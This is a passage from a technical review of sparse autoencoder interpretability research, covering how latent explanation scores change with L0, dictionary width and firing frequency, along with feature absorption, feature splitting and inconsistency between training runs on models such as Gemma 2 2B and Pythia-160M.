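On Gemma 2 2B, the score rises at every step as L0 falls, at both widths. In the narrower dictionaries it rises by 0.137 over a 15-fold reduction in L0, or 0.035 per halving, and in the wider ones it rises by 0.037 per halving. Scores show no sign of leveling off at the sparse end, where the last step brings the largest gain at both widths, almost 0.05. The table stops at an L0 of 84, so it can't show whether scores keep rising below that, where a dictionary may have too few active latents to represent the text properly.

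The trend is much larger than the variation between training runs. Ghosh and colleagues also trained each dictionary on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. At a given penalty, the amount of data changed the narrower Gemma dictionaries' scores by less than 0.04. Even with 5 million tokens, the score rose from 0.703 at an L0 of 1,400 to 0.829 at an L0 of 83.

The 90-dictionary study's L0 labels for its ReLU dictionaries may be too low by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. The study lists L0 values from 50 to 820 for six penalties. Ghosh and colleagues used the same penalties on a layer of Gemma 2 2B that the study also covers, and measured L0 values from 84 to 1,290. The two studies used different training text, so their L0 values need not match exactly. Labels that are too low would not change the direction of the trend, but they could distort comparisons between ReLU and TopK at supposedly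 equal L0.

The other designs on Gemma 2 2B have only two L0 targets, 80 and 160, and their measured L0 values are close to them.

| Design | 16,384 latents, L0 near 80 | 16,384 latents, L0 near 160 | 65,536 latents, L0 near 80 | 65,536 latents, L0 near 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.755 |
| Matryoshka | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.817 |

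The sparser dictionary scores higher in all six pairs, by 0.032 on average, which is close to the ReLU result. The difference ranges from 0.003 for the wider Matryoshka dictionaries to 0.058 for the wider JumpReLU ones, but a single pair is too noisy to show whether a low L0 raises scores more for some designs than others.

### Why the effect is weaker on Pythia-160M

Scores for the ReLU dictionaries on Pythia-160M hardly change with L0. They stay between 0.713 and 0.733 over a sevenfold range of L0, and the highest score is near the middle of that range. Scores for the 65,536-latent ReLU dictionaries rise more clearly as L0 falls, from 0.683 at an L0 of 1,998 to 0.717 at 408, but at less than half the Gemma rate.

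One possible explanation is that Pythia-160M has much smaller activation vectors than Gemma 2 2B, with 768 entries instead of 2,304. An L0 of 163 is 21% of 768, whereas the sparsest Gemma dictionary has an L0 equal to 4% of its vector length. The ReLU dictionaries on Pythia-160M may never become sparse by this measure. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores on Gemma 2 2B still fall from 0.749 to 0.712 as L0 rises from 24% to 56% of the vector length, while the Pythia scores are flat over a similar range.

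Training method makes a larger difference than L0 on this model. A BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 205 scored 0.807, compared with 0.727 for the ReLU dictionary with an L0 of 163. Among the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the sparser dictionary scored higher in four of the six pairs, and its average advantage across all six was less than 0.01.

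Measured L0 can also differ greatly from its target. With both targets set to 80, the 16,384-latent BatchTopK dictionary had a measured L0 of 125 and the 65,536-latent one had 268. A difference between their explanation scores could therefore come from L0 rather than width.

Model size may not be the deciding factor, since the two models also differ in training data and in the layer studied. On the larger Qwen3-8B, ReLU dictionaries with 65,536 latents scored 0.777 at an L0 of 2,004 and 0.797 at 1,355. The score rose by about 0.035 for each halving of L0, the same as on Gemma 2 2B, although this estimate comes from just two dictionaries.

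### Does L0 matter apart from making latents rarer?

Width and L0 rose together in the Tree SAE results, so those results left open whether the average score depends only on mean firing frequency. If it does, quadrupling the width should raise the score as much as dividing L0 by four, or by about 0.07 on Gemma 2 2B.

Ghosh and colleagues' scores do not fit this account. In the table of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries, quadrupling the width at the same L0 lowered the score in five cases out of six, by 0.011 on average. A more direct test compares the 16,384-latent dictionaries with an L0 near 80 to the 65,536-latent ones with an L0 near 160. The wider dictionaries have twice the L0, but their average latent fires half as often, on 0.25% of tokens instead of 0.5%. They scored lower in all three designs, by 0.029, 0.067 and 0.032, whereas they should have scored higher if rarity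 were all that mattered.

This suggests that the number of latents active together affects scores in a way that mean firing frequency does not capture. The main uncertainty is the share of dead latents, because if more than half of the latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, the live ones would fire at least as often as those in the narrower dictionaries.

The result also conflicts with SAEBench, where scores generally rose with width in all seven designs. SAEBench averaged over many L0 values and included dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, so the gain from width could come mainly from the step between 4,000 and 16,000. Karvonen and colleagues also trained on The Pile, a mix of books, code, papers and web pages, while Ghosh and colleagues trained on FineWeb, which contains only web pages. On Gemma 2 2B, the evidence that lower L0 raises scores is therefore more consistent than the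 evidence that greater width does.

The Tree SAE experiment used GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors are as long as Pythia-160M's. If L0 has little effect on models like these, raising it eightfold would not have lowered scores much. In that case, scores did not generally rise because width also had little effect, rather than because the two effects canceled out.

### How L0 can distort other comparisons

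L0 affects scores so strongly that a difference in L0 can make one training method look better than another. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new method at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary dictionaries with ones trained to preserve the language model's output. The two kinds had similar explanation scores when their L0 was similar, but when they preserved the model's predictions about equally well, the output-trained dictionaries scored higher in two of the layers tested.

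The output-trained dictionaries need fewer active latents to preserve predictions equally well, so they have a lower L0 in the second comparison. The simplest explanation for their higher scores is that they were sparser. The pairs do not prove this, because the training method changed along with L0, but scores did not clearly differ at similar L0, which counts against the training method being responsible.

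A less obvious example comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who compared two ways of choosing training activations. They tested random sampling against farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen and so gives a more varied set. Farthest-point sampling produced higher explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons, and they present this as an effect of data selection.

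However, farthest-point sampling also lowered L0. For BatchTopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, random sampling gave L0 values close to the targets of 80 and 160, while farthest-point sampling gave 51 to 58 and 102 to 116. If scores rise by 0.035 each time L0 halves, these reductions would raise scores by an average of 0.019 across the six comparisons. The actual average rise was also 0.019, so lower L0 could account for all of it.

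The reduction probably comes from the size of the selected activations. Farthest-point sampling favors long activation vectors, and the ones it chose for Gemma 2 2B were 19% to 29% longer than average. A firing threshold learned from them would be too high for many latents on ordinary text. For Matryoshka dictionaries with 65,536 latents, however, farthest-point sampling raised scores by 0.03 to 0.10, considerably more than would be expected from the change in L0.

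Other studies include several L0 levels but show little about their effect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate latents from dictionaries with L0 near 20, 75 and 150, and used a language model to score 154 dictionaries. They pooled the sparsity levels when reporting the results. Pooling is reasonable for comparing JumpReLU with other designs, as long as each design has a similar mix of L0 values, but it hides any difference between L0 values of 20 and 150. At the rate seen on Gemma 2 2B, that difference could be about 0.1 on a detection test.

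### The detection test also changes with L0

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes a version of SAEBench's 14-passage detection test in which each passage is 21 tokens long. A passage counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum value on any token, so a random passage can also be active. This happens more often when L0 is high.

If a latent fired independently on each token with frequency $f$, a random passage would be active with probability

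$$1 - (1-f)^{21}$$

With 16,384 latents, the mean firing frequency is 0.31% at an L0 of 50 and 5% at an L0 of 820. Four of the 14 passages are chosen because the latent fires in them. A latent with the mean frequency has a 6% chance of firing in each of the other ten at the lower L0 and a 66% chance at the higher one, so it would fire in about 5 of the 14 passages at the lower L0 and about 11 at the higher. The difference would be smaller for a typical latent, because real activations tend to cluster in the same passages and most latents fire less often than the mean.

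This affects how much a scorer gains by answering "no". A scorer that answered "no" to every passage would get 0.67 at the lower L0 but 0.24 at the higher one. A narrow description leads the scorer to answer "no" to most random passages, so it is also penalized more as L0 rises. Part of that penalty is deserved, because the description does miss many activations. But the score also depends on the mix of passages, so the same kind of description can score differently at different L0 values.

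The results on Pythia-160M suggest that the changing mix of passages does not by itself cause the large fall in scores on Gemma 2 2B. The 16,384-latent ReLU dictionaries for the two models cover similar L0 values, so their mean firing frequencies are also similar. If the changing mix were enough to lower scores substantially, both models should have shown a large fall. But between an L0 of 163 and the highest value in each sweep, the score fell by 0.090 on Gemma 2 2B and only 0.014 on Pythia-160M.

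## Why do latents become more specific, and can a dictionary be too wide or too sparse?

A low L0 limits how many latents can help reconstruct a token, and a wide dictionary has more latents to choose from. In both cases, training tends to replace general latents that fire together with specific latents that fire alone. Specific latents are often easier to describe, which is probably partly why explanation scores rise as width increases or L0 falls. But the same process can also produce latents with simple descriptions that score well even though they are wrong.

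### Why training favors specific latents

Suppose a language model represents "dog" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one shared by all animals and one specific to dogs. It represents "cat" in the same way. A sample of text mentions each word 10 times and no other animals. A dictionary with separate latents for animals, dogs and cats reconstructs both words perfectly, with two latents active each time, or 40 activations. A dictionary with two latents, one for the direction animal-plus-dog and the other for animal-plus-cat, also reconstructs both words perfectly, but with 20 activations. It has no latent for animals in general.

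A sparsity penalty directly rewards using fewer active latents. In a TopK dictionary, using fewer latents for one concept improves reconstruction by leaving room for others. If $k = 2$ and "dog" appears in a legal contract, separate animal and dog latents fill both places, and the reconstruction omits whatever the model represents about legal text. A combined animal and dog latent leaves one place for that information. The loss does not reward a latent for being general.

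Width matters because a dictionary needs many latents to have one for every combination of attributes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and shape, are enough if two are active for a blue square. If the dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. In general, $m$ attributes with $v$ possible values each need either $mv$ latents with $m$ active or $v^m$ latents with one active. For four attributes with ten values each, that means 40 latents with four active or 10,000 latents with one active.

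Even a narrow dictionary may learn a common combination at the expense of a rare feature, as Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features?* Suppose that features A and B occur together on a share $q$ of tokens, that feature C occurs on a share $r$, and that the dictionary has only three latents. Each feature has length 1, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Replacing C's latent with one for A and B together saves $\lambda q$ per token on average. It also leaves C out of the reconstruction, which adds $r$ to the error but saves the $\lambda r$ that C's latent would have cost. The combination therefore lowers the loss when

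$$\lambda q > (1 - \lambda)\,r$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, training favors a latent for the combination over one for C if the combination is more than nine times as common as C. A wider dictionary has room for C, but Till points out that training may instead use the extra latents for combinations of A and B in different proportions.

### Feature splitting in real dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting in latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The split between letters and digits matches a real difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so a digit token is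 normally followed by something else, and the digit latent makes the model less likely to predict another digit.

They suggested that the language model has some ideal set of very specific features, which narrow dictionaries summarize and wider ones come closer to listing. Till's account is that many of the specific latents may instead be combinations of more basic features. Both accounts imply that wider dictionaries will have more specific latents, but they differ on whether those latents are closer to the units the model uses.

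Some splitting may have no natural end. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a loop, which has no obvious separate parts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that a dictionary can slightly reduce its loss by covering a single circular feature with many latents that each fire on a small part of it. If one latent is active at a time and the latents are evenly spaced around the circle, each additional latent reduces the error a little. The average squared error is about 2.3% of the feature's squared length with 12 latents and about 0.03% with 100.

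### How a general latent develops exceptions

In the first example, the animal latent disappeared because the text mentioned only dogs and cats. This example adds 20 mentions of other animals, which the model represents with the animal direction alone. The table compares three dictionaries on the 40 animal words.

| Latents | Total activations | Active latents per animal word | Total squared error |
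|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 40 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Animal, dog and cat, with animal firing on every animal | 60 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Animal-plus-dog, animal-plus-cat, and animal firing only on other animals | 40 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last dictionary has the lowest loss, and its animal latent fires on horses and herons but not on dogs or cats. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

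They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let $f_1$ be a general feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_2$ a specific one that never occurs without it, such as the word "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The specific latent's direction is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and the general latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ when both features are present. The reconstruction is then perfect for any $\delta$:

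$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

If both features occur on a share $p_{11}$ of tokens and the general one occurs alone on a share $p_{10}$, the average L1 penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so it is lowest at full absorption. This calculation lets the specific latent's direction grow longer without adding to the penalty. Many dictionaries fix every direction's length at 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty in those dictionaries, but by $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, per shared token instead of 1.

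Chanin and colleagues found the same result when they trained an autoencoder on synthetic data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped firing if both were present. Varying the general feature's strength made this absorption partial, so its latent still fired when both were present, but at about a fifth of its usual value.

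A real example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". Another fires on "short" and contributes some of the "starts with S" direction. The overlap between their directions is small, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent does when it fires. Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" latent's direction, removing that latent had no significant effect.

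A latent with exceptions like this can still earn a high explanation score. Suppose that 5% of tokens start with S, scattered evenly through the text, and that the latent misses one in twenty of them. The explainer's examples contain many marked S-words and few unmarked ones, so it writes "words starting with S". A detection test then uses 100 active and 100 inactive passages of 32 tokens each. Every active passage contains an S-word that the latent fires on, but about 8 of the inactive ones contain an S-word that it misses. A scorer that follows the description will get those 8 wrong and the rest right, for a score of 0.96. Someone relying on the description to find every S-word would have no warning about the exceptions, and the same problem could arise with a latent for deception or bias.

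### How absorption changes with width and L0

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognize words that start with the letter.
2. Find the latent that best tracks the letter. If adding another latent clearly improves classification, treat the pair as a harmless split. One dictionary, for example, has separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l".
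3. Collect the words that the probe recognizes but on which none of these latents fires.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much every other latent helps the model name the first letter. Count the word as absorbed if one latent matters much more than the rest and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe recognizes. It is probably an underestimate because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues extended the method for SAEBench to cover all layers, partial absorption and multiple absorbing latents.

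Both studies found more absorption in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In SAEBench, absorption grew with width in all seven designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. Greater width and lower L0 also usually raise explanation scores, so a rising score does not show that latents have become more reliable.

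L0 also affects the kind of mistakes latents make. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0, they fired on more of the right words but also on many wrong ones. No dictionary's latents classified first letters as well as the linear probe did.

All of this evidence comes from spelling, which is a convenient but unusual test. Every word has a first letter, so each general feature occurs alongside thousands of specific ones. Absorption could be less common for features with fewer or less regular subtypes. However, the proof requires only that one feature always implies another, which is true of many concepts.

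### Can L0 be too low?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that most published dictionaries have an L0 below it. Researchers usually treat L0 as a compromise between sparsity and reconstruction, with no correct value. The paper's claim concerns features that tend to occur together or apart, even if neither implies the other.

A short calculation shows why a low L0 would mix such features. Suppose that feature A is present on 60% of the tokens where feature B is present, but the dictionary can afford only B's latent on those tokens. If B's latent also adds an amount $c$ of A's direction, the expected squared error from A is

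$$0.6(1-c)^2 + 0.4c^2$$

The error is 0.6 when $c = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 0.24 when $c = 0.6$. Training therefore pushes B's latent to include some of A, even though this makes it wrong on the 40% of tokens without A. When A is rarer than usual alongside B, B's latent can instead reduce the error by subtracting some of A, because the decoder's constant term may already add the average amount of A to every reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter in this way.

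They tested the idea on synthetic data with five features, of which two were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another at the correct solution and trained it further with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents moved away from that solution and mixed in a feature correlated with the rest. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct features, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

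*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses synthetic data with known features, found that the design with the best reconstruction did not recover the features best. This is separate evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether latents are correct.

Setting L0 too low early in training can cause lasting damage. In the 50-feature experiment, an autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features. One that started at 2 still had many wrong latents after reaching 11.

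When the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable L0 by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap. Directions overlap more when many latents contain pieces of the same features. On the synthetic data, the average overlap between pairs of latents, measured by absolute cosine similarity, was lowest at the true L0.

For language models, they also used a related measure of how strongly ordinary activations align with latents' directions. Most latents should be irrelevant to any given token, so large values for latents in the middle of the ranking suggest mixing. In dictionaries for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks, which test whether a few latents can identify a labeled concept, peaked near the same L0.

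The case for a correct L0 is weaker in language models than on synthetic data. For the Gemma dictionaries, the measure had a long, nearly flat stretch, and its lowest point was somewhere in that stretch rather than at the bend near 200. At an L0 of 750 on another Gemma layer, some latents seemed to become less mixed while others became more so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the best L0 differs between latents, in which case no single setting would be right for all of them. The best L0 for Gemma 2 2B also depends on the test:

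| Test | L0 with the best results |
|---|---|
| Explanation scores in Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries | The lowest available, 84 or 107 depending on width |
| First-letter classification by single latents, layers 0 to 12 (Chanin and colleagues) | About 25 to 50 |
| First-letter classification by single latents, layers 13 to 25 (Chanin and colleagues) | About 50 to 100 |
| Sparse probing (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | About 200 |
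| Changing one attribute without affecting others (Karvonen and colleagues) | Above 400 |

Given these differences, nobody has established that an L0 of 200 is correct, even for this model. The argument about mixing could still hold, since some tests may be poor measures of whether latents are correct.

Mixing could easily go unnoticed in explanation scores. The synthetic experiments found errors in the latents' directions, but an explanation score depends only on where a latent fires. A latent that fires reliably on French poetry would score well even if its direction included a negative Harry Potter component. The error would matter to someone who used the latent to change the model's behavior.

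### Is there a correct width?

Leask and colleagues tested whether wider dictionaries simply come closer to a complete list of the model's features, which would make the widest one available the best choice. They did this by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and compared latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

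Latents from a wider dictionary fell into two groups. Novel latents had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrower dictionary, and adding them to it generally improved its reconstructions. Reconstruction latents closely resembled existing ones, so adding them represented the same information twice and made reconstructions worse. However, replacing the similar latents in the narrower dictionary with these reconstruction latents improved reconstruction on average and lowered L0.

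Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it fired, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the wider one. The narrower dictionary was therefore missing information, as well as describing some things too broadly. No dictionary appeared complete at any width, since reconstruction error kept falling with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, although the improvements became smaller.

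Wider dictionaries also contained latents that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on the language model's activations. It had 2,304 units and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many of the units resembled latents in a dictionary of 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

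They checked whether such breakdowns made sense by giving GPT-4o mini descriptions of the units and asking it to choose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The Einstein latent is therefore partly a combination of more general ideas, and the rest could be information specific to Einstein or error in the meta-SAE. "Albert Einstein" is an easy description to write and test, so a high score doesn't help us determine whether the latent is a basic unit.

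A single width can be too narrow for some features and too wide for others. A reader commenting on the post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* noted that any dictionary will split some features too finely and miss others because they are too rare. The post combined latents from several dictionaries into one that reconstructed activations better than ordinary dictionaries with the same number of latents. But the combined dictionary tended to have a higher L0, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing better latents.

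Different layers may also need different widths. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found that the shape of a layer's activations predicts how quickly reconstruction improves as the dictionary widens. In experiments with 150 synthetic shapes, the number of independent ways the data could vary controlled the rate of improvement, and curvature controlled the error left at the largest width.

### Latents found in only one training run

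Dictionaries of the same width can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a match as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

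Even across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other dictionaries. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries approach a single correct list of latents as they grow.

Paulo and Belrose also wrote and scored descriptions for every latent in two of the dictionaries. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations and scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other run had a vague description that scored 0.56. A good score is therefore evidence that a latent follows a recognizable pattern, but not that another training run would produce the same latent.

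Separate runs can easily agree on a mistake if it lowers the training loss every time, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are correct. ReLU dictionaries agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did, but they had the most absorption in SAEBench. Lower L0 also increased agreement among the TopK dictionaries.

### An unlimited dictionary with one active latent

Taken to the extreme, the training objective rewards a dictionary that is useless for interpretability. With unlimited width and an L0 of 1, it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can do this for any finite set of different, nonzero activation vectors. Let latent $i$ have the encoder direction $x_i$ and the bias $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i\|^2$. Its output for an activation $x$ is then

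$$x \cdot x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_i\|^2$$

The output is largest when $x_i = x$, so the autoencoder always selects the right latent. A decoder direction of $2x_i/\|x_i\|^2$ then reproduces $x$ exactly.

A commenter on Till's post raised this limiting case, and someone replied that a one-layer encoder might not be able to reach it, because latents would also fire on similar activations. An ordinary ReLU encoder does have this problem, but TopK avoids it by keeping only the largest output. The commenter argued that splitting features too finely might still be better than splitting them too little, since researchers could trace how the model uses the pieces. The reply was that a real dictionary has a limited number of latents, and using them for common combinations could leave out rare features altogether.

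In a dictionary of unlimited size, each latent would fire on one token in one passage, so a description that quoted the passage could be perfectly accurate. But no latent would fire on both "dog" and "cat", or even on two mentions of the same dog in different sentences.

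## How does the score depend on how often a latent fires?

Within a single dictionary, latents that fire often usually get lower explanation scores than latents that fire occasionally. The evidence is clearest for dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are so few that they barely affect an unweighted average score, although they can supply a tenth or more of all activations. Many other latents fire too rarely to be scored. Firing frequency could partly explain why scores change with width and L0, but L0 probably has some effect of its own.

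### How firing frequencies are distributed

Lieberum and colleagues plotted firing frequencies for dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents, all with an L0 near 50 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They measured each latent on 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At this L0, the mean frequency falls from one token in 330 in the narrowest dictionary to one in 10,500 in the widest. Most latents in the wider dictionaries fired less often, but a small cluster of very frequent latents remained.

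Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar imbalance in TopK dictionaries for layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B. They raised $k$ in proportion to width, so the mean frequency was about 0.39% at all three widths. They then ranked the latents from most to least frequent. In the middle of the ranking, frequency fell roughly as $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is between 1.0 and 1.2. The rarest latents fired even less often than this rule predicts. With $\alpha = 1$ and a constant $C$, the latents between ranks $R$ and $10R$ contribute about

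$$\sum_{r=R}^{10R} \frac{C}{r} \approx C \ln 10$$

active latents per token, whatever the value of $R$. The 900 latents ranked 101 to 1,000 therefore supply about as many activations as the 9,000 ranked 1,001 to 10,000, but a random sample of latents contains ten times as many from the second group.

Ordinary training does not discourage such an uneven distribution. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that a penalty on L0 controls only the mean firing frequency. One latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs the same penalty as 500 latents that fire on 0.1% each. TopK likewise fixes the number of active latents but not which ones they are. Training will keep a dense latent if it reduces the reconstruction error enough.

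The number of frequent latents also depends on the training method. Cunningham and Conerly counted them in four dictionaries in the June 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The last column gives the minimum share of activations that come from latents firing more than 0.1% of the time, calculated by assuming that each latent fires at the lowest rate its threshold allows.

| Dictionary | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens | Minimum share of activations |
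|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 | 21% |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 | 17% |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 | 14% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 | 1% |

Which dictionary design has more high-frequency latents depends on the threshold used to define them. The Gated dictionary had fewer latents that fired more than 1% of the time than the ReLU dictionary, but almost 14 times as many above 0.1%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar reversal at higher thresholds in dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had more latents above 10% than Gated ones did, except at very low L0, where there were almost none. At the 1% threshold, Gated dictionaries had about as many as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more when L0 was higher. The histograms at an L0 of about 70 show that this happens because TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries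 have a small separate group of very frequent latents, whereas Gated dictionaries have extra latents between 1% and 10%.

Dead latents complicate these comparisons because, with the original Gated training method, about 40% of latents at layer 20 fired on fewer than one token in ten million.

### How a few dense latents affect the average

The Gemma 2 9B dictionaries had at most 78 dense latents each. If 78 latents each fired on 10% of tokens, they would together add about 8 to L0, which is 11% of all activations when L0 is 70. If they each fired on 30% of tokens, they would supply a third. These figures are illustrations, and the true share could be higher or lower, because 78 is the largest possible number of dense latents and 10% is the lowest possible frequency for each.

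An ordinary average gives every latent the same weight. If dense latents score 0.55 and all others score 0.76, including the dense latents lowers this average by 0.0001. Weighting each latent by how often it fires increases the drop to 0.023 if dense latents supply 11% of activations. A random sample of 1,000 latents, the number SAEBench scores per dictionary, would contain no dense latents more than half of the time.

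Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages because the ordinary one can mislead. In their extreme example, most latents in a dictionary each respond to one pair of neighboring tokens, while a much smaller group reconstructs the whole activation vector. Gemma 2 9B's activation vectors have 3,584 entries, so a group with one latent per entry would be less than 3% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. The dictionary would get an excellent ordinary average because token pairs are easy to describe, even though the small group would do nearly all the reconstruction.

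The two averages also show whether frequent latents tend to score lower. If latent $i$ has frequency $f_i$ and score $s_i$, the frequency-weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, s)}{\bar{f}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{f}$ are the ordinary averages. If weighting lowers the result, frequency and score are negatively correlated. The weighted average is much noisier, though. In a sample of 400 latents where one fires on half of all tokens and the other 399 fire on 0.1%, the single dense latent gets 56% of the weight.

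### How scores change with frequency

Cunningham and Conerly found early evidence that dense latents are hard to interpret. In a TopK dictionary with $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed "largely uninterpretable". Some dictionaries with high $k$ had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens and had no clear explanation. They were not concerned about the most frequent latents in a dictionary with $k = 20$ and 256,000 latents. They based these judgments on inspection. When they rated 100 random latents without knowing which dictionary each came from, they found no clear difference between designs, as expected if dense latents are too few to appear in a random sample.

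Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the same pattern in JumpReLU dictionaries, where latents that fired very often tended to be less interpretable but improved as L0 fell. The August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that dense latents were about equally interpretable across several training methods. The problem therefore doesn't seem specific to one design, although that comparison covered only dense latents.

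Smith and colleagues measured how scores vary across the full range of firing frequencies. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A language model read each latent's description and estimated the latent's maximum activation in each test passage. The score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. When they grouped latents by frequency, average scores fell as frequency rose at every L0 they tested. However, a variant trained with an extra penalty on frequent latents still had some interpretable frequent latents, so a high firing frequency does not by itself make a latent hard to describe.

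*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) shows that the way scores are averaged can change which kind of latent scores better. The paper compares binary latents, which are either 0 or 1, with continuous latents, which can take any positive value. Both were trained in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. On the small model SmolLM2-135M, binary latents matched or beat continuous ones on ordinary averages of the fuzzing score, but often did worse when latents were weighted by how often they fired. The binary transcoders had more very frequent latents, which tended to score poorly. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%.

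The table gives their results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over four layers.

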